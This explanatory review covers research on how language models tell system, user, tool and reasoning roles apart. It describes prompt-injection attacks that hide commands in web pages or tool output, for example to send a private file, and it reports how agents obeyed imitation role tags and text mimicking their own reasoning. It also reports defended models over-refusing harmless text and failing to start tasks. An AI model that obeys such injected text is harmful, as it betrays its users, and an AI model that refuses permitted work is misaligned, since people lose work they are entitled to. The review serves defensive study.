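Training examples in which tag and style conflict can also still contain other cues that match the tag. If system messages always come first, for example, position agrees with the tag even when style does not, and a model can learn to go by position. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports such shortcuts in models trained to separate roles. For a tag to gain authority of its own, the training data has to separate it from every other cue the model could use instead.

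## Recognising a role versus recognising an attack

A model can resist a prompt injection without using the role tag. Suppose an assistant fetches a web page containing a request to send a file of the user's passwords to a stranger, and the assistant doesn't send it. Ye and colleagues, following Wang and colleagues, distinguish two possible reasons. With role perception, the model identifies the page as tool output and treats every request on it as information, whatever the wording. With attack recognition, the model refuses because the request resembles the many requests for password files in its safety training.

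The difference matters when an attacker writes something new. Role perception would still work, because the text would still come from a web page. Attack recognition only stops requests that resemble earlier attacks, and it can make a model reject harmless text that resembles them.

Standard tests can't tell the two apart, because they put hostile text only in low-privilege roles, and so does the training data. A model that ignored every tag and refused anything that sounded hostile could get a perfect score. Testing with attacks that were not in the training data doesn't solve this, since the model may simply have learned a broad idea of what attacks look like. Only the last two rows of this table separate the explanations:

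| Text | Location | With role perception | With attack recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | User message | Follows it | Follows it |
| Attack-like instruction | Web page | Ignores it | Ignores it |
| Attack-like instruction | System message | Follows it, if it is otherwise acceptable | Refuses it |
| Ordinary-looking instruction | Web page | Ignores it | Follows it |

Developers have a practical reason for leaving those rows out. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI training set that puts adversarial instructions only in lower-priority roles, so a short program can grade each response by checking it against the higher-priority instruction alone.

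### The same sentence in two roles

Wang and colleagues tested what happens when the system message contains an attack-like sentence. They wrote 50 prompts covering ten fields, such as finance and law. In each prompt, the system message told the model to help with general questions but to answer certain requests with a fixed refusal. A financial assistant, for example, could give general tips but no specific investment advice. The user then asked for what the system message ruled out.

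The researchers added a sentence telling the model to ignore its constraints, either in the user's message or at the end of the system message. They sampled ten responses to each prompt from GPT-3.5 and from a version they had fine-tuned on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy of Wallace and colleagues.

| Model | Refusals with the sentence in the user message | Refusals with the sentence in the system message |
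|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-3.5 tuned for the hierarchy | 99.8% | 99.2% |

The original model was more willing to drop the constraints when the instruction to do so came from the system message than when it came from the user message. The tuned model refused almost every time in both cases, so training meant to teach it about roles had nearly removed its sensitivity to them. A standard test would have covered only the user-message case, where the two models look the same.

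The tuned model may have been right to refuse. A system message that sets a constraint and then cancels it contradicts itself, and a cautious model might reasonably keep the constraint. The model could also have identified the role correctly and refused anyway. The test is small, and the researchers built their own training data, so the result doesn't measure any model that OpenAI trained for the hierarchy. But it does show that a model can have a near-perfect refusal rate and still be almost insensitive to roles.

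### Training without attacks

Wang and colleagues then designed an experiment in which attack recognition could not help, because the training data contained no attacks. In their simple setting, the system message always holds the instruction and the user message is always data. They avoided the more realistic case, in which users may give instructions that don't conflict with the system message, because a failure there could mean that the model had failed to recognise the conflict rather than the role.

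The training set had about 2,300 examples built from 50 system instructions. GPT-4 wrote user messages that could be read either as data or as a request. In one example, the system message instructs the model to say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user message is "What if humans could live forever?" The model should reply "Hypothetical" rather than answer the question.

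The team fine-tuned the open-weight models Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, training only small additions to the parts of each model that determine how strongly tokens attend to one another. In the tests, the system message made the model a password checker, and the user messages were attacks people had written for the online games Gandalf and Tensor Trust. Extraction attacks are meant to make the model reveal its system message, and hijacking attacks are meant to make it grant access without the password.

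At first sight, training helped a lot. Llama resisted 90% of one set of Gandalf attacks, up from 10%, and 33% of Tensor Trust extraction attacks, up from 4%.

The researchers found that one of the easy attacks that still worked had the user asking for a grammar check, a task that had been among the system instructions in training. They suspected that the model was following familiar types of task wherever they appeared, so they swapped the system and user messages in held-out examples and changed nothing else. A model that relied on roles should have followed the new system message. Llama's outputs stayed largely the same, so it was relying on the type of task.

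This is the problem from the two-cue example in a real model, because the tag and the task type had always agreed in training. The team added swapped examples to the training data, with target responses that ignored whatever was now in the user message. Llama then resisted 96% of Tensor Trust extraction attacks, up from 33%, and 72% of hijacking attacks, also up from 33%.

### Closeness to the start

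These better results depended on another shortcut. In both the training and test data, the system message contained only the key instruction. Real system messages often begin with general remarks, such as that the model is an AI assistant and should be accurate. When Wang and colleagues put such sentences before the key instruction, the model became much easier to attack. The same sentences did less damage when they came after it.

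In a simplified attack, the system message told the model to answer "Yes" or "No", and the user tried to make it begin with a different word. Llama resisted every time when the key instruction came first, but less than half the time once the first few insertions had pushed that instruction later.

The inserted sentences were instructions themselves, so their meaning could have been the cause. Wang and colleagues therefore inserted meaningless filler tokens instead. In another test, they changed only the position numbers, which mark each token's place in the sequence. In both tests, the farther the key instruction was from the start, the less the model treated it as an instruction. They concluded that the model gave special authority to the first few tokens and treated everything after them about equally, whichever role it came from.

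They suspect this happens because pretrained models already mark the start of a text strongly, whereas role delimiters are rare in pretraining. One result supports this explanation. When they also trained the model's internal representations of the delimiter tokens, resistance to extraction rose only from 33% to 35% on Llama and from 70% to 75% on Gemma.

### A gap in the position numbers

If delimiters are too weak a signal, developers could reinforce the difference between roles in another way. Wang and colleagues proposed position-enhanced fine-tuning, which leaves a gap in the position numbers between the system and user messages. With a gap of 512, if the last system token is number 8, the first user token is number 521 instead of 9. The numbers still increase by one within each message, so the model can follow the word order. Software assigns the position numbers, so an attacker who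 only writes text cannot remove the gap.

The table shows the share of attacks that Llama resisted. The last two columns each add one change to the original 2,300 examples.

| Attacks | Before training | Original examples | Swapped examples added | Position gap added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| Gandalf, ignoring instructions | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
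| Tensor Trust, extraction | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

On Llama, the gap nearly doubled resistance to extraction, made little difference to resistance to hijacking, and slightly reduced resistance to one set of Gandalf attacks. On Gemma, resistance to extraction rose from 70% to 92% and resistance to hijacking from 37% to 50%. When the researchers combined the gap with swapped examples, both models also handled general remarks at the start of the system message better. The gap reduced accuracy only slightly on ordinary inputs, where Llama judged 96% or 97% of passwords correctly, depending on the size of the gap, compared with 98% after standard fine-tuning.

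Wang and colleagues argue that fixing each shortcut with more data leads to an endless cycle, because another will probably turn up, but their own results are less discouraging. Swapped examples worked better than the gap on Llama, and further examples with general remarks at the start of the system message reduced the position shortcut too. Each fix worked on its target, and two fixes are too few to show that the cycle never ends. The experiments do show that a model can score well after a fix and still rely on another shortcut.

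It is also unclear how the gap would work in an agent. The experiments used one system message followed by one user message, whereas an agent's input may switch between user, assistant and tool dozens of times. Role embeddings, which mark every token with its role, would suit such inputs better.

### Harmless text that resembles an attack

A defence that works by recognising attacks should also produce false alarms. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, looked for them in Llama 3 and Mistral models trained with two published defences, StruQ and SecAlign. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate parts of the prompt and trains the model to follow only the instructions. SecAlign shows the model pairs of good and bad responses to injections and trains it to prefer the good ones.

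In one test, the researchers put two unrelated multiple-choice questions in a prompt and asked the model to answer both. The questions came from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects. The table gives the share of questions for which the researchers found no answer in the response. They call this the refusal rate, although it also includes empty or garbled responses.

| Model | First question unanswered | Second question unanswered |
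|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the defended models treat later text as suspicious. The Llama results are weak evidence for this, because the researchers put the second question in the "input" role, which these defences reserve for untrusted data. A model that declined to answer it could be working as intended. The Mistral results are more convincing because both questions were in the same block of text with no role tag between them, so role perception cannot explain why the model answered only one. Attacks in the training data usually came late in the prompt, and the model seems to have learned to treat text there as suspicious.

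Li and colleagues also report that a single word associated with attacks can raise false refusals by up to 50%. That figure comes from LakeraGuard, a separate filter that screens prompts before a model receives them. LakeraGuard flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of a different set of 113 harmless prompts, each containing three such words. When the researchers removed the words from those 113 prompts, it still flagged 47.7%. The words therefore accounted for only about 11 points of the 49-point difference, and something else about the prompts must explain the rest. Removing the words had a larger effect on another filter, ProtectAIv2, which went from flagging 53.9% of the prompts to 23.8%.

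The effect on the defended language models was smaller. Li and colleagues asked them to judge whether each prompt was an injection rather than respond to it. Llama with SecAlign wrongly flagged none of the ordinary prompts and 15.9% of those with attack-related words, while the undefended Llama wrongly flagged 2.2% and 7.1%, respectively. Mistral with SecAlign flagged almost nothing in either set.

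In a follow-up study, *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) found more false refusals. They tested models on 61 harmless passages of technical documentation that used words such as "override" and "bypass" in their normal senses. The undefended Llama 3 refused none of them, but it refused 24.6% with SecAlign and 70.5% with StruQ. The defences also made agents worse at starting tasks. Across 97 tasks, the undefended model took a valid first step 97% of the time, compared with 53% for SecAlign and 23% for StruQ. The agents had not yet received any outside text at that point, so they could not have been mistaking it for an attack.

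Such damage can be avoided. Meta's own version of SecAlign, on Llama 3.1, took a valid first step 95% of the time and refused only 0.2% of harmless text. The 0.2% must come from a larger set of passages, since one refusal out of 61 would be 1.6%. The training recipe evidently matters a great deal, even for models of about the same size.

### Larger and newer models

These models are small or old, which is a good reason not to apply the percentages to current systems. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, the open models have 7 to 9 billion weights, and Wang and colleagues used only 2,300 examples and adjusted a small part of each model. Leading developers train much larger models on far more varied conflicts. Several studies from 2026 have looked for similar problems in stronger models.

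To reduce false refusals, Guo and colleagues at OpenAI recently trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts that included harmless requests made to look forbidden. Its score on Tensor Trust attacks rose from 0.86 to 0.94, while its score on matched cases, where the higher-priority message allowed what the user wanted, stayed about the same (0.91 before and 0.90 after). A model that refused everything resembling an attack would have failed the matched cases, so GPT-5-Mini must have been comparing the request with the higher-priority instruction. But it could have done so from the wording and order of the messages, without using their tags.

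Conflicts between ordinary instructions are a cleaner test, because there is no attack to recognise. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open-weight models, with up to 122 billion weights, on incompatible instructions about matters such as how to format field names. It kept the wording fixed and varied each instruction's position, role and any written label naming its source. Position still had a strong influence across 1.9 million replies. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either.

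How often models followed an operator's policy over conflicting later messages depended on the model family. With the policy at the start of the system message, Qwen 3 models followed it in 6% to 17% of conflicts and Qwen 3.5 models in 12% to 42%. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which put the policy in the developer message, followed it in 63% and 76%. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow the instruction hierarchy. Size does not explain the difference, since the largest Qwen model is slightly bigger than the larger gpt-oss. These figures exclude replies that followed no instruction. Counting those as failures lowers the gpt-oss figures to 35% and 51%, compared with about 30% for the largest Qwen.

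Laddha and colleagues also found that the role itself had an effect. When the policy came last, gpt-oss followed it 88% of the time as a real developer message, but only 54% to 63% of the time as the same labelled text in a user message. So training can make a role tag influence a model beyond the effects of position and wording. However, the instructions were short and synthetic, and gpt-oss differs from Qwen in its chat format as well as its training.

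Two other studies find similar variation. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system and user messages, and on the same conflicts placed inside one message. Some models gave the system message extra authority, some showed little difference, and some followed it less than the single-message results predicted. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) changed only a written note on whether a piece of evidence came from a trusted source. A misleading statement marked "untrusted" still had about half as much influence on the models' preferences as the same statement marked "trusted". Because the note was plain text, the result may not apply to role tags.

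The most direct evidence about leading commercial models comes from *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents everyday tasks, such as reading an email and adding a meeting to a calendar, and hid a second task in the tool output. The hidden task came from the same pool as the users' real requests, so only its location was suspicious, as in the last row of the table at the start of this section. The surrounding text imitated a user's style and the look of role tags but contained no real special tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro carried out the hidden task 72.5% of the time, and every other model tested, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, did so more than 95% of the time. The researchers let the text through unfiltered, whereas a real tool might remove or alter the imitation tags.

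Models have the capacity to identify roles. Edelman and colleagues point out that a transformer with only two layers could work out each message's role from the real special tokens. To find out which cues models use instead, the researchers made either the content or the apparent structure of a snippet misleading, then asked the models whether it came from a tool. Misleading content hardly ever led Gemini 3.6 Flash to misidentify the source, but imitation tags did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content.

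The team then trained a two-layer model on artificial conversations to see how such differences might arise. After training on clean conversations, the model relied on content and resisted imitation tags. Further training taught it to resist misleading content, but it did so by relying on anything that looked like a tag, so imitation tags now fooled it.

Qwen3.5-27B, a full-sized language model, showed a similar lack of transfer. Before fine-tuning, imitation tags and misleading content both fooled it completely. Fine-tuning against either one worked very well, even on versions held out of training. But training on imitation tags gave no protection against misleading content. Training on misleading content raised accuracy to only 36.2% on a few kinds of imitation tag, and gave no protection against imitations of Qwen's own format. Edelman and colleagues accept that developers may eliminate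 this weakness by training on such examples, but warn that this would not guarantee that a model learns to rely on the real tags.

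## What role tags do inside the model

Behavioural tests show which cue a model followed, but not how the role tag affected its processing of the text. Ye and colleagues looked for this effect in the numbers that four open-weight models compute for each token. In all four, the style of a passage influenced an internal measure of role far more than its tag did. Other researchers have since reproduced parts of this work and questioned how much it explains.

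### Reading a role from activations

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. These activations depend on the token and the tokens before it, so a role tag can change the activations of every token that follows it.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations as input. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results to get a total for each role, and converts the totals into probabilities. For a token with activations h, the probability of role r is:

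P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

Here w_r is the list of weights for role r, b_r is a constant, and the sum runs over all the roles. Researchers fit the weights to tokens whose roles they know. The probe does not affect the model's output.

Text in user tags is usually a question or a request, so a probe trained on real conversations could do well by detecting requests. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages from the kind of web text used in pretraining and put a separate copy of each in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags. For example, a line advertising a barbecue class for beginners would appear once in each role.

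Every passage appears in every role, so its words don't reveal which role it has. The probe can succeed only by detecting how the tag changes the activations of the words after it. The researchers excluded the tags' own activations and added filler text so that a token's position would not reveal its role.

The result is a role probe, which gives each token a score for each role. A user score of 80% means the probe estimates, from the token's activations, an 80% chance that the token comes from text in user tags.

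### One conversation with three sets of tags

Ye and colleagues first tried the probe on a short conversation with gpt-oss-20b, the smaller gpt-oss model. A user asks how to grow tomatoes, then asks where and when a beginner in Austin, Texas, should plant them. Before each answer, the model writes reasoning in a clipped style, starting with "The user wants".

They ran this conversation through the model with its correct tags, with no tags, and with all of it inside one pair of user tags. The table shows how strongly each kind of text scored as its original role.

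| Original text | Score | Correct tags | No tags | All tagged as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning | Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User's messages | User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Model's answers | Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The first column of scores is a check on the method. Although the probe's training data included no conversations, it separated the three kinds of text well. The average user token scored only 3% for reasoning, and the average assistant token only 5%.

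The other two columns are more surprising. Removing the tags hardly changed the scores, even though the probe was trained to detect the effect of tags. When the reasoning was inside genuine user tags, it still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. Ye and colleagues conclude that tags and style affect the same internal feature, and that style affects it more.

### Two hundred conversations and four models

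A single conversation about tomatoes could be unusual, so the researchers repeated the test with 200 conversations. They kept the human-written messages but had each model generate its own replies. They then put each whole conversation inside tool tags, as if an agent had fetched it from a web page. If the tags determined the scores, the user score of the human messages should have fallen to nearly zero.

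| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

Changing the tags lowered the user score by only 3 to 12 percentage points. The models' own replies still had assistant scores of 85% to 98% inside tool tags. The tags had some effect in every model, but it was small compared with the effect of style.

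These figures probably overstate what happens in a typical prompt injection, because a whole dialogue between a user and an assistant offers many cues to who is speaking, and few web pages contain such a dialogue. In a separate set of 100 attacks on gpt-oss-20b, Ye and colleagues hid a command in an ordinary web page. The command averaged a user score of 51% and a tool score of 33%. The user score was still higher, even though the command came from a tool, but the gap was much smaller.

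### From scores to behaviour

The scores would matter little for security if they were unrelated to the model's behaviour. To test for a relationship, the researchers asked a gpt-oss-20b agent to summarise a web page that also contained a command to send a private file to an outside server. They kept the command the same but varied the text around it in 212 ways. Some versions attributed the command to the user or a tool, some imitated the message formats of other models, and some had no relevant cue.

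The researchers ran 1,000 trials and measured the user score of the command alone. The agent obeyed the command 2% of the time in the group of trials with the lowest user scores, compared with 70% in the group with the highest. They could calculate the score before the model generated any response.

One possible explanation is that the versions mentioning the user were better attacks regardless of their user score. These versions made up only 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. Ye and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression that controlled for the role each version claimed. A user score 10 percentage points higher still went with about 1.8 times the odds that the agent would obey.

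Text that imitated the style of a model's own reasoning also made models more likely to comply with requests they would normally refuse. Rewording that text without changing its meaning cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 10%.

### System text and position

For the system role, position seems to matter more than style. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted gpt-oss-20b's standard system message, correctly tagged, about 100 tokens in. The message had a system score of about 5%, similar to the untagged text just before it. Untagged text at the start scored close to 100%, and the score fell steadily from there.

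This agrees with the finding in the previous section that fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models gave special authority to the first few tokens. The two studies used different models and methods, which makes the result more convincing. We would also expect this result from the two-cue example, because a genuine gpt-oss system message always comes first.

Ye and colleagues suggest that this is why system messages lose influence as they get longer. That seems plausible, but they measured the effect in only one model and say that training on system messages varies a lot between models. Their test also put the system message in the middle of shuffled conversation, which gpt-oss would never normally receive.

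### What a high score means

Ye and colleagues describe the scores as measuring how a model perceives roles. A more cautious reading is that they measure how closely a passage's activations resemble those that a certain tag produces. Under this reading, a passage could resemble user text while the model still had an accurate record of the passage's tag.

As a small example, suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers. The first is tag + style and the second is style alone. The tag is +1 for user and −1 for tool. Style is +3 for text that sounds like a user, −3 for text that sounds like a web page, and 0 for neutral text.

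The probe's training text is neutral, so the second number is always 0 and the probe learns to use only the first. For a sentence on a web page that sounds like a user, the first number is −1 + 3 = 2, so the probe classifies the sentence as user text. But the second number is 3, and subtracting it from the first gives −1, the value of the tag. The tag can therefore be recovered from the two numbers, but this probe was never trained to do that.

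Training on identical text therefore ensures that the probe learns an effect of the tag, but something other than the tag could also produce that effect. Ye and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they say that tags and style share a feature "up to overlapping linear projections". Their results show that style can imitate the internal effect of a tag, which is a significant finding, but they don't show that the tag has been lost.

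Edelman and colleagues provide some evidence that a different probe can do better. They trained probes to tell whether each token was tool output, using artificial conversations with several messages instead of single passages. The best training conversations contained only random tokens. These probes almost perfectly separated clean conversations from ones with injections that had fooled the model. Probes in the style of Ye and colleagues did worse, even when Edelman and colleagues chose the best of more than 100 configurations. They call the Ye-style probe an "inconsistent interpretability tool".

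The exact percentages from the original probes now look less reliable, because they depend on the probe's training. But the improved probes still support the central idea, because they detect successful injections by finding text in a tool message that the model represents as coming from somewhere else.

Edelman and colleagues also asked a model directly who had sent a passage. In their tests, the model attributed part of a tool message to the wrong source if and only if that part was an injection that had fooled it. This is a useful check because it involves no probe. It is less useful as a defence because an attacker can include an instruction about how to answer the question. With such an instruction, Qwen3.5-27B misattributed only 25% of the injections and Gemma 4 31B almost none, although the injections still worked and the probes still detected them.

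The software that runs a model always has access to each token's true role, so it can compare that role with the probe's reading and flag any mismatch. Ye and colleagues suggested this use but did not test it. The method can catch only injections that impersonate another role, and it needs access to the model's activations, which outsiders do not have for closed models. According to Edelman and colleagues, Anthropic already uses linear probes to flag injected instructions for Claude Opus 5.

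### A thermometer or a lever

Even an accurate reading might not identify the cause of the model's behaviour. Owain Mogford, a professional AI security tester, rebuilt the experiments with gpt-oss-20b on a single consumer graphics card. His main results went in the same direction as the originals but differed in size. But he argued that the score could be like a thermometer, which can show that someone is ill, although cooling it doesn't cure them. Perhaps style makes the model comply by some other route and also raises the score.

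To find out, Mogford changed the activations directly while leaving the text alone. The first method was steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations as the model runs. Steering along the probe's reasoning direction changed the score a lot and the model's compliance very little. This result fits the thermometer explanation, but a control showed that steering was too weak to settle the question. In the control, Mogford steered along the average difference in activations between attacks that had worked and attacks that had failed. This should have changed compliance if any direction could, but it hardly did.

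Mogford then tried patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. Replacing the activations of a successful imitation of reasoning with those of its reworded version cut the success rate from 75% to 25%. But a random change of the same size lowered it just as much, so the result is not evidence about roles in particular.

Mogford still leans slightly towards the thermometer, for two reasons. About 95% of the difference in activations between the original and reworded texts lay outside the directions the probe uses, and the score no longer predicted success among texts of the same style. The first reason seems weak, since rewording a paragraph changes many things unrelated to roles. The second is more of a problem for the theory, but Mogford had only 16 harmful questions, which leaves little variation to detect within each style.

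Ye, posting as charlescye, agreed with much of this. Ye called the probe's directions "downstream measurements" of the internal feature and said the team's early success with steering had not proved robust. But Ye said the paper claims that confusion about roles causes models to obey injections, not that the particular direction found by the probe is the cause.

For the first claim, Ye relied on a method from economics called instrumental variables. When researchers cannot control a suspected cause directly, they look for something else that changes it and see whether the outcome changes too. In the agent experiment, this was the text around the command. Ye considered three explanations for why the user score and compliance rose together:

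- Confusion about the role makes the model comply.
- Compliance raises the score. Ye ruled this out because the researchers measure the score before the model responds.
- Some third factor raises both. Ye argued that it would have to change with real tags when the content is constant, respond to false claims about the source, and affect compliance. Anything that did all of this would be the role itself or part of it.

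This is a good argument, but Ye assumes that one hidden factor must account for everything, when the surrounding text could have two separate effects. For example, a statement that a command comes from the user could raise the score and, separately, make the command stand out from the rest of the page. An instrument identifies a cause only if it affects the outcome through that cause alone. In the regression, the score still predicted success among versions with the same claimed role, which makes a separate effect less likely to be the whole explanation but can't rule it out.

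Ye considers the experiments with imitated reasoning less conclusive, since rewording changes many things at once.

### Directions that change behaviour

A direction that is good for reading a feature can be bad for changing it. Balp-Straffon and colleagues studied conflicts between system and user messages in Llama-3.1-8B. Several methods could predict from the activations which message the model would follow, but the methods found quite different directions. On the four conflicts used for steering, the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance with the system message only from 13% to 16%, while the average of four separate probes raised it to 53%. So Mogford's failure to change behaviour with the probe's own direction is not strong evidence that the model ignores role.

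A later steering experiment on gpt-oss-20b had more success with a different direction. It presented the same command after a false statement that it came from a user and after a false statement that it came from a tool, and used the difference in activations as the direction. Adding this direction to commands with the tool statement raised the rate at which the agent obeyed from nearly 0% to nearly 80%. Subtracting it from commands with the user statement reduced the rate to almost 0%. Random directions did not have the same effect.

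This is the best evidence so far that an internal representation of the source influences compliance. It does not completely close the gap in Ye's argument, because the direction contains everything the two statements change about the command, including any effect unrelated to role. The experiment also covered only one model and one kind of attack, with 50 trials at each strength.

In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied where in the model such changes have an effect. Each prompt was a user message containing a command that the model should either carry out or treat as data, for example by summarising it. A probe could distinguish the two uses even when the researchers reversed the link between quotation marks and the right answer after training.

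They then paired requests for a weather service with requests for a calculator and copied only the part of the activations along this direction from one request to the other. In layers 18 to 22 of Qwen-2.5-7B, the model switched tools in 82% to 98% of cases. In layers 8 to 16 it never switched, although a probe could already detect the distinction there, so a successful probe doesn't reliably show where the model uses the information.

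The size of the late effect is puzzling, however, because both requests in each pair were genuine instructions. If the direction represented only the difference between instructions and data, copying activations along it should have had little effect. The direction probably also carries information about which tool to use. In a more relevant test, reducing the activations along the same direction in layer 24 lowered the success rate of injected commands from 46% to 26% without affecting ordinary tasks. But the direction came from different uses of a command inside user messages, so it does not directly measure role tags.

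### Newer and larger models

Ye and colleagues probed four open-weight models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and they leave larger models to future work. Every model they tested represented user and assistant text in clearly different ways, but fewer separated reasoning as clearly. They also say that gpt-oss-20b suits the method unusually well, so the tomato conversation, which comes from that model, is a favourable case.

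Willison (2026) took the paper as confirmation that models cannot distinguish their privileged text from untrusted input. That claim goes beyond the evidence, since scores from four models do not rule out that a model could learn to make the distinction.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the method to two newer models of moderate size, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and found weaker results in the same direction. They tested 2,000 injections on each model and compared them with 1,000 harmless prompts. They used the system score, whereas Ye and colleagues had used the user score for this kind of attack. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen injection scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, so 0.5 is chance.

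| Model | Injections that worked | Injections that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The role score was higher for successful attacks in both models, as the theory predicts, but the difference in Gemma was small. A method that measures how far the model's attention moves away from the original instruction was better at identifying successful attacks, with 0.95 on Qwen and 0.89 on Gemma.

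Outsiders cannot probe the leading closed models, so the evidence about them comes from their behaviour. Edelman and colleagues tested six of these models on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks that also includes malicious requests. They measured how often each model carried out a malicious request, both when the request came directly from the user and when it was hidden in tool output that imitated a user's message.

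| Model | Request from the user | Request in tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

For four of the six models, the source made almost no difference. Their refusals seem to have depended on the request itself. The two other Claude models were noticeably less likely to obey the hidden request, so the problem varies even within one company's models. As in the test with everyday tasks, the attacks combined a user's style with unfiltered imitation tags, so the results show that leading models can confuse sources, but not that style alone is enough.

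The trick of imitating a model's reasoning has become less effective. Ye and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that most leading closed models could now resist it. They think these models have learned to discount text that doesn't sound like their own reasoning, but still don't identify roles correctly. They offer this as an interpretation and did not measure the closed models' internals.

### Noticing an altered history

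Research on prefilling supports part of that interpretation. Prefilling means putting text the model did not generate into the assistant's part of the conversation. Safety researchers often do this to see how a model would continue after a bad start. The role tag is genuine, so a model that relied only on tags would treat all of the inserted text as its own.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice when someone else has written part of their response. They asked harmless questions on which each model had a stable preference, such as whether it would choose indie games or blockbusters. They then inserted reasoning or an answer in favour of the other option into the model's response, let the model continue, and asked it whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else.

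Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on the type, and never rejected its own text. Its detection rate for altered reasoning rose to 95% with the researchers' most effective prompt. Opus 4.5 is no longer Anthropic's newest model, but it was much more capable than the models Ye and colleagues probed. The researchers could not insert text into its hidden reasoning, so they used an imitation reasoning section in the visible answer.

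Across the eight models in this test, how well a model detected insertions had almost no correlation with how often it resisted them by returning to its original preference. Style strongly influenced detection. When another model reworded the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it much more often but were not consistently more likely to resist it. Resistance depended mainly on whether the inserted text contradicted the model's usual preference.

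Detection also depended on other superficial cues. In one experiment, the testing software accidentally left hidden formatting tags in some messages, and Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a reason for thinking it hadn't written those messages. In a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost any of the assistant messages, including most of those from its own successful attempts.

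In a more controlled test, the researchers replaced single assistant messages in ordinary conversations and asked 14 models how likely it was that a message had been tampered with. Opus 4.6 did best, rating a replaced message as more suspect than an original one about 80% of the time, where chance would be 50%. But when the researchers only asked the models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement.

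Stronger models can sometimes tell that a genuine assistant tag encloses text they didn't write. This limits how far results from smaller models apply to them, since a crude imitation may no longer pass as the model's own words. But stronger models seem to do this by judging style more finely, so a better imitation can still fool them. Explicit detection fell when Wang, Mahajan and colleagues gave the model writing the insertions a few of the target model's own responses to imitate.

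Ye suspects that heavy training against attacks has taught models to trust their own reasoning less and to give less weight to roles in general. In Ye's informal experience, models that notice altered histories well also tend to resist injections well. Ye thinks it is bad for safety to trade models' trust in their reasoning for resistance to attacks, because people who monitor a model's written reasoning need the model to act on it.

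## Misreading a label versus disregarding it

When a model obeys an instruction on a web page, two different failures can look the same from outside. The model may have misidentified the instruction as the user's, as the role probes suggest, or it may have correctly identified the text as coming from a web page and followed it anyway, because training never gave the source enough weight.

Misreading a label and disregarding it need different remedies. A model that misreads sources needs a clearer signal, or training that separates the role tag from the style of the text. Instructing it to put the user ahead of web pages won't help much, because it already treats the web page's text as the user's. A model that disregards sources needs to learn the order of privilege, or to be reminded of it at the right moment. A more conspicuous tag wouldn't help, because the model already identifies the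 source correctly.

### Long answers or short ones

When two harmless instructions conflict, neither is disguised. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) combined 100 ordinary tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, with six pairs of incompatible constraints, such as "at least 300 words" and "less than 50 words". They put one constraint in the system message and the other in the user message with the task, then swapped them, which gave 1,200 conflicts. A program checked which constraint each reply satisfied.

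The six models, all from 2024, followed a single constraint 75% to 91% of the time. When two constraints conflicted, they followed the one in the system message only 10% to 46% of the time, averaged over several versions of the prompts. Adding a sentence to the system message saying that its constraint must always be followed helped somewhat, but the best result was only 64%, for GPT-4o on the simpler prompts.

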